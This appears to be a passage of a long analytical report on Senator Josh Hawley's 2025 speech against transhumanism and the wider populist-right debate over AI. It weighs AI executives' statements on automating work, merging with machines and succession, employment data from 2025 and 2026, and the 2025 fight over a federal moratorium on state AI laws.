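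This makes Hawley's case for restraint stronger than it looks, because it doesn't depend on his misreading of Huxley and sincere denials from Silicon Valley don't refute it. It also means that the word "transhumanist" adds little to his case. Unemployment and concentrated power are not goals of transhumanism as its adherents define it. They are "transhumanist goals" only to someone who already accepts that the whole project is about an elite replacing common people.

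Motives still matter to a government deciding whether to trust a company's promises, which would want to know whether the founders regard human replacement as a danger or a success. Motives also help predict what the companies would do if AI proved more capable than anyone has planned for. But these are reasons for close supervision, and they depend on evidence about particular people.

### What Hawley proposed

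He ended with four groups of proposals.

The first is a right to a vocation, by which he means meaningful work that can support a family. He argues that AI may make workers more productive but should not simply replace them, and that "most jobs should be reserved for humans". His examples are driving cars and trucks, entering into contracts, advising on critical medical treatment and acting as a legal agent.

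Hawley calls the training of AI models on copyrighted work the largest copyright theft in history, and says the models have taken in enough to fill the Library of Congress 22 times. He wants property rights in specific kinds of data, legal liability for companies that use it, and full repeal of Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

Hawley's third proposal includes "sensible guardrails". Companies would have to report each time they replace a worker with a machine, and the government would inspect all frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable ones. Strict technical standards, and perhaps age checks for chatbots, would protect children. His fourth proposal is to let states pass their own AI laws while Congress decides what to do. He reminded the audience that the Senate had just rejected a plan to block such state laws for ten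 years.

Hawley's proposals all concern work, property, children or the power of companies. Surprisingly for a speech against transhumanism, none addresses embryo selection, brain implants or research on ageing, even though he fears a genetic caste system. The proposals follow from the fourth premise and do not depend on his reference to Gilgamesh.

Hawley's proposal to reserve some jobs for humans is his boldest and least developed. His examples rest on two different reasons. People may want a human to advise on a dangerous operation or sign a contract because somebody must answer for the decision. That reason barely applies to driving, where the company that runs the vehicle could answer for a crash. The reason for reserving driving jobs is that truckers need the work. But if self-driving vehicles prove safer than human drivers, a law that keeps them off the road will cause avoidable deaths,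 mostly among ordinary people.

His distinction between making workers more productive and replacing them is also hard to apply. An AI system that lets one clerk do the work of two has made that clerk more productive. Whether the second clerk keeps a job depends on how much more work the employer has, which an inspector couldn't determine by examining the software. The reporting rule might help because it would produce figures, but companies would have a strong incentive to describe layoffs as something else.

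Hawley's inspection proposal is more modest than it sounds. Its stated purpose is to "better understand" what the companies plan to build and release, and the speech does not say what should happen if inspectors object to what they find. He later wrote bills that go further. Of all his ideas, inspection has the widest appeal outside the populist right, because people who care only about losing control of AI would want it too.

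### "Creatures—not gods"

Hawley's political argument rests on a religious premise. "We are, when all is said and done, creatures—not gods", he said, and he concluded that because there is only one God, no man or class of men may rule over the rest. He had used the idea before in his NatCon speech in Miami, where he credited the Bible with the idea of a state "ruled by men, not by gods" (Senator Hawley's office, *ICYMI*, 2022). He returned to it in 2026 at a black-tie gala in Washington, held by the populist think tank American Compass and attended by about 500 people (American Compass, 2026). He said there that the strong have no claim to rule the weak, since the Creator has endowed everyone with rights, and promised that "the technology will answer to our principles" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*).

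John Locke made a similar argument for equality in the seventeenth century: since one maker made all of us, none of us exists for another's use. The argument is respectable, but it is a reason to reject any claim by enhanced people to be masters, not a reason to reject enhancement itself. However far they surpassed the rest of us, enhanced people would still be created beings with no better right to rule than anyone else.

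People who don't believe in God can share Hawley's fear for a different reason. Thomas Hobbes thought people were equal because they are close enough in strength and intelligence that nobody can safely dominate the others. Unlike equality before God, this rough equality is a fact that technology could change. Hobbes's account therefore explains better than Hawley's why a class of enhanced humans, or of people who command superhuman machines, would endanger a republic.

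Churches that share Hawley's premise have drawn different conclusions from it. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, also warns about a few companies holding the power over AI, and describes putting a human artefact in God's place as idolatry. But it bases human dignity on the belief that God made people in his image, not on their frailty, and treats technology as part of their collaboration with God. In May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution, and that AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. His concern about labour is close to Hawley's, but he raised it without Hawley's theory about transhumanists.

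In the same month, the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent Trump an open letter that favoured rapid development of AI tools that help to cure diseases but opposed autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. Hawley's objection begins when people try to stop being mortal, so the moral he draws from Gilgamesh is a reason to refuse a cure for ageing. The pastors' letter gives no such reason.

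### Bovard, Miller and Sankar

Hawley spoke at a conference where the theme had come up from the first session. The conservative outlet The Daily Signal reports in *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025) that earlier NatCons had debated technology mainly in terms of censorship, economic concentration and culture. At the 2025 conference, nearly half the panels were explicitly about technology and nearly all the speakers distrusted the industry, according to Nguyen's report for The Verge, *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*.

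In the opening speech, Rachel Bovard called transhumanism an existential threat "straight from the mephitic boardrooms of hell", and advised any young man of the tech right who found gene-edited babies intriguing to throw away his phone and talk to more girls. She defined transhumanism as the belief that technology can raise human capacities beyond their present limits. Taken literally, that definition covers anyone who thinks such enhancement is possible, including Hawley, since the caste system he describes would depend on it. Her claim that a conservative cannot be a transhumanist "by definition" only works if the definition also includes approval of enhancement.

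She was more accommodating about alliances. According to The Argument, she compared right-wing technologists to the serpent in Eden, then moments later said that conservatives should want them all in the coalition because "politics is about addition". She warned only against a second "dead fusionism", referring to the Cold War alliance between free-market and social conservatives. Many at NatCon believe the free-marketeers benefited more from that alliance.

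Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, did not want an alliance. On a panel called "AI and the American Soul", he argued that superintelligence might exterminate humanity, and that even if it didn't, it would ruin education, work, marriage and religion. He wanted a worldwide halt to its development and a campaign to shame its makers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". To the objection that China would build it instead, he replied that the two countries were racing off the same cliff and could both stop. Both governments would have to believe the danger was real and be able to check on each other, which is likely to be harder than Miller suggested.

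Some hours later he confronted Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, a company that sells data and AI software to the American military among others. Sankar had just compared the founders of technology companies to the Founding Fathers. Miller told him that the AI industry shared virtually no ideology with national conservatism. He called its people "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists" who explicitly want mass unemployment and see humanity as a "bootloader", the small program that starts up a larger one. (The image is Musk's, who wrote in 2014 that he hoped it was not true of us.)

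Sankar agreed that the secular culture of Silicon Valley had filled "the God-shaped hole in their heart" with a belief in artificial general intelligence, but he rejected what Miller inferred from it. He said that AI could no longer be held back, but that this "doesn't imply a transhumanist future", and he saw AI as a tool for enterprising Americans. This answers the objection to the inventors' motives fairly well, because their beliefs don't determine how other people will use the technology. It doesn't answer the objection to AI's effects, since a tool for enterprising Americans may still put other Americans out of work.

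Miller's position is quite different from Bovard's, though their use of the word "transhumanist" on stage in September made them sound as if they agreed. Bovard objects to enhancement as such. Miller opposes succession and the wish for it that he finds among some transhumanists. In comments after the conference, he described himself as an agnostic and said he had no objection to embryo screening or modest genetic improvement.

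Dean Ball, who had recently left the White House and was one of the few optimists present, told Nguyen that conservatives could have a reasonable discussion about making chatbots safer for children, but not if the real aim was "a sort of religious war against technology and technologists". Miller's language gives Ball good grounds for this complaint, but the complaint fits Hawley less well because he asked for specific laws and said AI could serve working people. Bannon, who closed the conference and three months later spoke of summoning a demon, also conceded that AI "could have tremendous upsides".

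The Argument's reporter counted perhaps a couple of hundred people at many of NatCon's main speeches, in a room with about 1,000 seats, and thought the conference felt far bigger online than in person. It is good evidence of what the officials and activists who attend were saying to one another, but a poor guide to what Republican voters thought.

### The conservative rebuttal

Some conservatives thought Hawley and Bovard had picked the wrong enemy. Later that month, The American Conservative's *The Severe Downsides of ‘Transhumanism’ Paranoia* called transhumanism "a fringe notion" whose importance conservatives exaggerate. According to the article, conservatives have wanted a unifying enemy ever since communism collapsed, and Hawley chose this one because it helps him win support for a pro-union populism that the right would otherwise reject. The article argues that Trump's voters turned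 out to oppose open borders, racial preferences and censorship, all of which it blames on the left. It cites the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, famous for his efforts not to age, as a harmless joke.

The article is right that the term is too broad, since it covers both Johnson's diet and technological growth in general. Hawley partly agrees about transhumanists like Johnson. He said in the speech that if a billionaire wants to spend his fortune trying to live forever, "why should I care?"

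But a fringe idea matters a good deal if the few people who hold it include the heads of the companies that build the most capable AI. The American Conservative does not examine what those people believe. An enemy can also be useful to Hawley and still be real, as communism was for conservatives. Hawley infers bad faith from the technologists' silence, and the article infers it from the enemy's usefulness to him, but both inferences are weak.

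The article is much stronger on automation. It argues that robots could pick fruit and help build houses, and that AI could do the coding for which companies now bring in foreign engineers on H-1B visas. A country that wants less immigration and has a shrinking workforce should therefore welcome both, and any limit on automation helps the lobbies that want more foreign labour. This argument is awkward for Hawley, whose allies also want immigration cut. He could answer that scarce labour raises wages, which is the purpose of restricting it. He could also point out that software able to replace engineers on visas can replace Americans in the same job. That makes coding a bad example for the article, while fruit picking is a good one because few Americans compete for that work.

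The article also warns that China will pull ahead if the United States hampers its own industry. This objection applies more to some of Hawley's proposals than to others. Keeping driverless trucks off the highway would cost the economy something, but it would hardly slow a laboratory that trains language models. Property rights in training data might slow the laboratory a great deal if Chinese developers kept using the same material without paying. Inspections could slow it a little or a lot, depending on whether companies had to wait for the inspectors.

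On other points, Hawley and his critics disagree less than their tone suggests. The American Conservative calls limits on automation "idiotic", yet it accepts better data security and protections for children, admits that people have reasonable suspicions about robots replacing humans, and would allow basic rules to stop a machine takeover. A separate article in UnHerd (2025), which warned Republicans against both abandoning growth and overreaching, found broad agreement at the conference on age checks for pornography, phone-free schools and limits on AI companions for minors. Hawley could pass much of his third group of proposals with votes from people who think his theory of transhumanism is silly, but they would not support reserving jobs for humans.

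## What AI companies and their leaders say about human work and the human future

Hawley offered little evidence about what named people in the industry believe, and The American Conservative, which accused him of paranoia, did not look for any. Plenty is available, because the heads of the AI companies have been writing and talking for more than ten years about what their products will do to work and to human beings. Critics often quote them without separating forecasts, warnings and goals. Someone who forecasts mass unemployment expects it to happen, someone who warns of it also wants people to prevent it or prepare for it, and only someone who is trying to bring it about has it as a goal. The distinction is harder to apply to AI executives because they are building the technology they make predictions about.

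### Forecasts, warnings and goals about work

OpenAI's charter, which dates to 2018 according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), commits the company to trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Critics on the left and the right read this definition as a plan to replace workers.

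An AI that can do a job better than people won't necessarily replace them. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because she can bill clients for the hours she would have spent typing. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it would protect some human work for as long as AI capacity stayed scarce. But Altman, in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity. People might still find jobs then, but where a machine could do the work equally well, no employer would pay a person much more than the machine costs to run. Altman also argues that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care much about machines, which may protect nurses more than bookkeepers.

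In the same essay, Altman expected "whole classes of jobs going away" but thought the world would get rich so quickly that it could consider policies it never could before. So OpenAI aims to build something able to replace most workers, and Altman predicted that it would replace many of them and accepted this as a downside.

A year later his tone had changed. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", since it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. A company could automate nine-tenths of paid work and still keep to that statement. The same document lists an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals. The company believes that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research, working alongside its staff. OpenAI therefore has a more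 definite plan to automate its own researchers' work than any other occupation. It says researchers will need such systems to make fast enough progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. If the plan works, it will also speed up everything else the company builds, which would leave other workers less time to adapt.

Dario Amodei made the prediction that Hawley used at NatCon. In May 2025 he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. He meant this as a warning, and wanted companies and government to stop "sugar-coating" the danger. He suggested a tax of perhaps 3 per cent on the revenue from each use of a model, with the proceeds redistributed. He also argued that democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage because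 they create economic value. Although Bannon counts Amodei among his four horsemen, this argument is very close to Hawley's own about work and the republic.

But Amodei added that "you can't just step in front of the train and stop it" and that people could only steer it. He had spent that day on stage promoting his company's ability to automate coding. He acknowledged the contradiction and said workers were still a little better off because of the warning.

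His position has moved several times since then, according to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, people will do the other 10 per cent and become about ten times as productive. In June he said that lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology. The May argument relies on the Jevons paradox, named after the Victorian economist who observed that more efficient engines led Britain to burn more coal. For employment to hold up, customers would have to buy roughly ten times as much of what the workers produce. They might buy that much more software, but they are unlikely to need ten times as many tax returns.

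Altman moved in the opposite direction. He told a conference in Sydney in May 2026 that AI would not cause a "jobs apocalypse", according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026). He thought OpenAI had been roughly right about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, and was "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level office jobs. In the same week, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a Vatican conference that AI might displace human labour "at very large scale", as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reported. The two companies sell similar products and know roughly the same things about them, so their disagreement suggests that knowing how to build AI is not much help in predicting its effect on the labour market.

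Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan in January 2025 that Meta and its competitors would probably have an AI that year that could do the work of a mid-level engineer. Axios notes that Meta announced a 5 per cent cut in its workforce soon afterwards. Musk told a technology conference in Paris in May 2024 that in a benign future "probably none of us will have a job". He is closer than Amodei to having that outcome as a goal, since he calls it benign and is building humanoid robots that would help to produce it.

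The clearest case is Mechanize, a start-up that Tamay Besiroglu, who had earlier co-founded the research group Epoch AI, launched in April 2025 with the aim of "full automation of all work" (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). In an essay quoted by the Cosmos Institute, its founders defend this aim by arguing that somebody will inevitably build agents that can replace workers entirely, because such agents will be so much more useful than tools that only assist workers. They say the only choice left is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

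Even if the conclusion about inevitability is right, it does not justify the hurry. A bookkeeper who loses her job in 2045 instead of 2030 has fifteen more years to retrain or reach retirement. The founders therefore need a separate argument that sooner is better. Matthew Barnett, another co-founder, said that if society becomes much wealthier, "that just outweighs the downsides of people losing their jobs". Whether it does depends on who receives the wealth. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* reports that the company had no detailed plan for distributing it, beyond the idea that a universal basic income might help.

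Mechanize is not a frontier developer, so its aim does not prove what OpenAI or Google wants, but it has some connection with them. Its backers include Jeff Dean, Google's AI chief, and it says it works with leading AI companies that it can't name. Dean may not have invested because of Mechanize's aim, but he almost certainly knew about it.

### Employment in 2026

Employment figures can't settle what the companies want, but they can test the forecasts, and they bear on how urgent the populists' demands are.

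Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an assessment of AI's effect on employment in July 2026, drawing on 18 months of the company's research. American unemployment stood at 4.2 per cent in June, there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and employment among people of prime working age was near its highest level in decades. As a more direct test, he compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that customers use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to automate with workers whose jobs contain few. If AI were replacing people wholesale, unemployment should have risen more in the first group, but it had not. He did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year. He also found no occupation in the Labor Department's database for which Claude handles every task.

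McCrory works for a company with an interest in calming people about jobs, but his findings don't simply repeat the company's position, since they also contradict its chief executive, Amodei. They make the early end of the period Amodei named in May 2025 look wrong, but they don't quite refute him, because that period runs until 2030.

McCrory concedes one exception. Employers have been hiring fewer young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those where AI can do many of the tasks. Lichtenberg points out that this agrees with the "Canaries" research at Stanford by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They use payroll records, which count actual jobs, to track employment by age in more and less exposed occupations. Their first version, in August 2025, found a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations.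 The gap had grown to 19 per cent in their August 2026 update, although its title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

The 19 per cent gap is relative, so it grows when employers take on fewer beginners in exposed occupations, and also when employment elsewhere rises. It doesn't mean that AI has put one young worker in five out of a job, and it is compatible with a study by Wu in September 2026 that found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates. People count as unemployed in official statistics only if they have no work and are looking for it. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now manages a café is employed, and one who has gone back to university is usually counted as neither employed nor unemployed. The unemployment rate can therefore stay flat while the jobs Bannon worries about, office jobs for people in their twenties, become scarcer.

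It is less certain that AI is the cause. One rival explanation is remote work. The occupations most exposed to AI consist largely of screen work, which is also the easiest kind to do from home. Beginners learn a good deal by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work remotely has less reason to hire beginners, whatever AI can do. If this explanation were right, the gap should mostly disappear among exposed jobs that people still do on site. In the first version of their study, the Stanford economists reported that their result held when they excluded occupations suited to remote work. This suggests that remote work is not the whole explanation, though it could still be part of it.

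Slower hiring is also the first stage of the collapse that Axios said in 2025 it expected. Employers would stop opening jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and only later replace existing staff with AI. The gap could be the start of that sequence or an ordinary adjustment in a healthy labour market. The evidence so far supports Bannon's narrow warning about entry-level jobs much better than his talk of an apocalypse.

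### Merging with machines

In 2017, when Altman co-chaired OpenAI but did not yet run it, he argued in *The Merge* that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces will all happen unless humanity destroys itself first. He wrote that two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict, so merging humans with AI is "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put everyone on one team. He guessed that without a merger, humans would be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade into a side branch of evolution.

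This essay is the best documentary evidence the populists have. In it Altman, who now heads a frontier developer, wrote that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants". But it is evidence about merging with AI, which Altman recommends because he thinks it is the way to avoid being succeeded by AI. His argument is weak. He assumes that AI will want to dominate the planet without explaining why it would, and if it did, it is hard to see why it would agree to merge with a slower partner.

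Altman also used "merge" very loosely. He believed the merge had already begun, because phones tell us what to do and social media feeds determine how we feel, and he thought becoming close friends with a chatbot could count as merging. Joe Allen's definition of transhumanism, under which anyone with a smartphone already takes part, is a fairly accurate account of what Altman meant, though it seems far too broad to describe what transhumanists believe.

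*The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, by the philosopher Émile Torres (2026), collects Altman's more radical remarks. It quotes him telling The New Yorker in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" was uploading our brains to the cloud, and that "I'd love that". It also reports that Altman signed up with Nectome, a company that wants to preserve people's brains for later uploading. Torres is a critic from the left but reaches a conclusion similar to Bannon's, that elites will merge with AI and leave everyone else behind. The essay's main evidence is that billionaires already live apart in gated communities and bunkers. It also wrongly claims that by Altman's own account "we will be enslaved and then eliminated", and that he calls this his best case. His best case in *The Merge* is a team that cares about the well-being of all its members.

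Altman has since softened the idea without withdrawing it. The 2017 essay had offered humanity only merger or obsolescence, but in *The Gentle Singularity* he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", that some people will probably decide to "plug in", and that many others will live in much the same way as before. He has also co-founded a start-up, Merge Labs, in a personal capacity. In January 2026 OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it was funding the company, whose long-term mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites reports that the funding round raised about $250 million from OpenAI and others.

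The start-up, one of the companies on Allen's list of Altman's investments, thinks healthy people will never choose a brain interface that requires deep surgery, so it is exploring ultrasound. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* describes the work as very early-stage. Controlling a computer by thought would not by itself make people post-human, but the company's name and mission make it hard to argue that Altman's 2017 essay reflected a passing mood.

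Musk's record is longer and more consistent. In 2014, before he ran an AI company, he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but that this was increasingly probable. He co-founded Neuralink in 2016 and xAI, a frontier developer, in 2023. Daily Maverick reproduces remarks, apparently from 2019, in which he called humans "hopelessly inadequate" against computers at games like Go and expected machines to surpass humans soon "in every single way". Torres reports his more recent claim that biological intelligence will soon make up less than 1 per cent of all intelligence on earth. Musk has always described this prospect as a danger and merging with machines as a way to cope with it. In practice, Neuralink's first human implant, in January 2024, served a medical purpose, helping a man with paralysis who wanted to use a computer.

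Google employed Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of a merger between humans and computers. His 2005 book predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the merger around 2045, according to Fortune (2026). By Torres's account, Google co-founder Larry Page personally recruited him in 2012. Kurzweil was still making such predictions while at Google, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI guru predicts humans and machines will merge within 20 years* (2017), but he did not run the company. He has said that people who decline to upgrade themselves "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Bannon, who is appalled by the prospect, makes nearly the same prediction when he argues that competition would force religious families to enhance their children.

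Bannon's other claim, that all the technology leaders talk about eternal life, is too sweeping. Altman has put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which hopes to add ten healthy years to human life. Amodei wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI might help double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Musk said in a 2022 interview that he didn't think people should try to live for a very long time, because society would stop changing if old people never died.

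### Who would welcome succession?

Musk dreads the prospect of AI taking humanity's place. Others, known as successionists, consider that outcome acceptable or good. In a 1988 book, the roboticist Hans Moravec called future robots humanity's "mind children" and expected them to take over from us as children do from their parents.

The Canadian computer scientist Richard Sutton is probably the most distinguished living defender of the idea that humanity should accept AI as its successor. He won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for helping to found reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by reward. In his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, he urged people to prepare for succession and not resist it. In a September 2025 interview, he again argued that nobody governs humanity as a whole, so no one can impose a common decision about AI; that researchers will eventually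 work out how intelligence operates and won't stop at the human level; and that the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power over time. He concludes that succession, by either machines or augmented humans, is inevitable, and suggests that we might regard the successors as our offspring and be proud of them.

The weak step in Sutton's argument is from the claim that succession by machines is inevitable to the claim that it is acceptable. Death is inevitable too, and people still reasonably try to postpone it. Comparing the machines to offspring also assumes that they would inherit something we value. Children generally do, because they grow up among us and share our nature, but a machine could be far more intelligent than its makers and care about nothing they cared about. Sutton has spent years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but he has never run a frontier developer.

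Elon Musk has said repeatedly that Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to digital life, in an argument at a party that different accounts place between 2013 and 2015. Page was then chief executive of Google or its new parent company, and Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014. Musk is a hostile source, but the physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, also described the quarrel in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. According to Tegmark, Page thought that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in the evolution of the cosmos, and that if we let digital minds be free, the outcome would almost certainly be good. This is the strongest evidence that the head of a leading AI company has ever welcomed the idea of digital life succeeding humans. However, it is a report of a private argument, and Page stopped running Google's parent company in 2019.

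Populist speakers constantly mention two other people, and the evidence on both is weaker than their reputations suggest. In June 2025 Douthat asked Peter Thiel, an investor who runs no frontier developer, whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated long enough for Douthat to remark on it, and clips of the pause spread widely. But when pressed on whether humanity should survive, Thiel said yes. He then complained that transhumanism is not ambitious enough, because it would change the body, while Christianity promises to transform the soul as well. This is a strange and certainly radical view of human nature, but it isn't a wish for machines to replace us, and his hesitation is weak evidence against the answer he gave.

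Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 contradicts both populist claims. Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, argues there that human wants are infinite, so job growth can continue forever, and that intelligent machines augment intelligent people. He rejects a universal basic income on the ground that people are meant to be useful, a sentiment that would fit in Hawley's speech. However, his list of "patron saints" includes Kurzweil and the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism. That movement wants technology to advance as fast as possible and, in its founding notes, disclaims any particular allegiance to biological life. Andreessen may not share all the opinions of the people he lists, and he puts humans first in the manifesto itself.

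Sutton, Altman in 2017, Amodei and the founders of Mechanize share the belief that nobody can stop the technology. People who believe this can keep building something they fear because they think their own restraint would change nothing. The belief also explains how a company can accept an outcome that none of its leaders would choose. It is open to challenge, and Altman and Pachocki partly gave it up in June 2026, when they proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary.

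### Sincerity and public relations

The companies now often say that AI should serve people. In *Our principles* (April 2026), Altman promised to resist the concentration of power, help everyone achieve their goals and let democratic processes, not just AI companies, make the key decisions. On 1 May he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them". In August he told a podcaster that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

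Many people don't believe Altman. Mother Jones (2026) reports that some of his former colleagues consider him "a pathological liar". If they are right, his reassurances are unreliable, but so are his earlier remarks about merging, and critics need a reason to give the earlier remarks more weight. One reason is that Altman had little to gain in 2016 and 2017 from saying that he would love to upload his brain, whereas a company that faces angry voters and new laws gains a great deal from saying that it puts people first. However, he may also have changed his mind over nine years.

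Conduct that costs a company money is better evidence than any statement. In its charter, OpenAI promises conduct of this kind. It would stop competing with another project and help it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The 2026 principles contain no such promise, only an expectation that there will be periods when OpenAI needs to collaborate with governments and other developers before going further. OpenAI also says it will change its positions as it learns more, which makes it hard to catch the company breaking them. But Altman did promise to be open about when and why they change, and outsiders can check whether he is.

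The Decoder also observes that the principles contrast power held by a few companies with power spread among the people, but offer the people access to AI rather than a variety of competing suppliers. On that view, OpenAI can remain a central provider and still describe itself as decentralising power. In February 2026, Altman predicted that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them (Fortune, 2026). If so, whoever owns the data centres could withdraw access, and subscribers would have little or no control over the future.

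Amodei's tax proposal costs Anthropic nothing until a government adopts it. He said, correctly, that it was not in his economic interest, but a firm would show much more commitment by paying 3 per cent of its revenue into a fund for displaced workers without waiting for a law. His warnings are similarly ambiguous, since they invite regulation but also serve as advertising to employers that the product can do a junior analyst's job. Anthropic has published research that contradicts its chief executive, which is a modest point in its favour.

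The most useful evidence would be what the companies tell their customers. If their salespeople promise employers a smaller payroll while their chief executives promise the public better tools, the public statements are advertising. A congressional committee or a court could obtain the contracts, pricing plans and internal forecasts that would show whether this is happening.

### How far the record supports the two claims

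The claim that the leading companies aim to replace human work is partly documented. OpenAI says in its charter that it is trying to build systems that can do most paid work better than people, and it has a target date for automating much of its own research. Amodei and Altman have both predicted large job losses and carried on, which is good evidence that they accept replacement as a consequence. Only Mechanize, a small start-up, states replacement as its purpose. The difference may not matter much to a worker who loses her job, but it matters to a legislator, because a company that regards job losses as a regrettable side effect might agree to pay for them, while a company that wants them would have to be forced to.

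The evidence supports only part of the critics' claim about a post-human future. Altman and Musk have both said that they expect humans to merge with machines, and both have invested in companies working to make it possible. Neither has said that everyone must take part, and Altman now says that many people won't. The claim that the current heads of the frontier developers want AI to replace humanity is unsupported. Altman and Musk have both described that outcome as something to escape, and the closest case, Page's, rests on other people's memories of a party about ten years ago. There is no comparable evidence that Amodei or Zuckerberg favors even a merger, though Amodei has expressed hope for longer and healthier lives. Bannon and Hawley therefore have good evidence that some of the most powerful men in AI accept a future that includes altered human beings, but little evidence supports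 their claim that the whole industry wants to be rid of everyone else.

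## The fight over barring states from regulating AI

The populist right first beat the tech right in Congress in July 2025, two months before Hawley's speech. The fight was over preemption, meaning federal action that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. Congress had passed few laws on AI, so a ban on state rules would have left AI companies with few rules written for them.

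### A ten-year ban in a budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, floated the idea at a hearing in May 2025. House Republicans then added it to the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's tax and spending package. *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* (Sullivan, 2025) reports that the House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, with the moratorium in a section on modernising federal computer systems.

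For ten years, the proposal would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) describes narrow exceptions for measures that promote AI, laws that apply to everyone and some criminal provisions. A state could still have prosecuted a fraudster who used a chatbot, but could not have enforced a civil rule written specifically for chatbots.

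Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Byrd rule keeps provisions that are not about the budget out of these bills. An outright ban on state laws would probably have broken that rule, according to Inside Global Tech (2025), so Cruz's committee made it a condition of federal funding instead. States that wanted money from BEAD, a $42.45 billion programme for extending broadband, would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The bill added $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure.

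Cruz and Democratic committee staff disagreed about how much money was at stake. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million, but the staff told Axios (2025) that they thought it covered the whole programme. Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law and AI, concluded that a court would most likely agree with the Democrats. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, first cleared the provision and then reopened her review. She finally insisted that the text limit the condition to the new money, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

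Divided evenly, $500 million comes to about $10 million a state, and the whole programme to about $850 million a state. California was unlikely to give up its AI laws for $10 million, so companies would have had to keep obeying them. Tying the moratorium to the smaller sum therefore satisfied the Byrd rule but made the moratorium nearly useless against the states the industry worried about most. Tying it to the whole programme would have given it real force, but would have hurt rural states that badly needed the broadband. In an interview with Nguyen in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Bannon said that Cruz would have made Republican states choose between protecting people from AI and connecting them to the internet.

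### One rule or fifty

The tech right's best argument is that AI models are used across state lines. Altman told Cruz it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could comply with 50 different sets of rules. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican quoted by Fortune (2025), pointed out that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. The libertarian Cato Institute adds that a Colorado or California law on model development can in practice regulate the whole country, because its effects reach far beyond the state. This should trouble anyone who believes in states' rights, because if developers build every model to satisfy California, people in Arkansas live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote out.

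State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, and states enacted 131 of them, about one in nine, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Thierer warned of "over 1,000 AI-related laws", in a statement quoted by Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, but that is roughly the number of bills introduced, not laws enacted.

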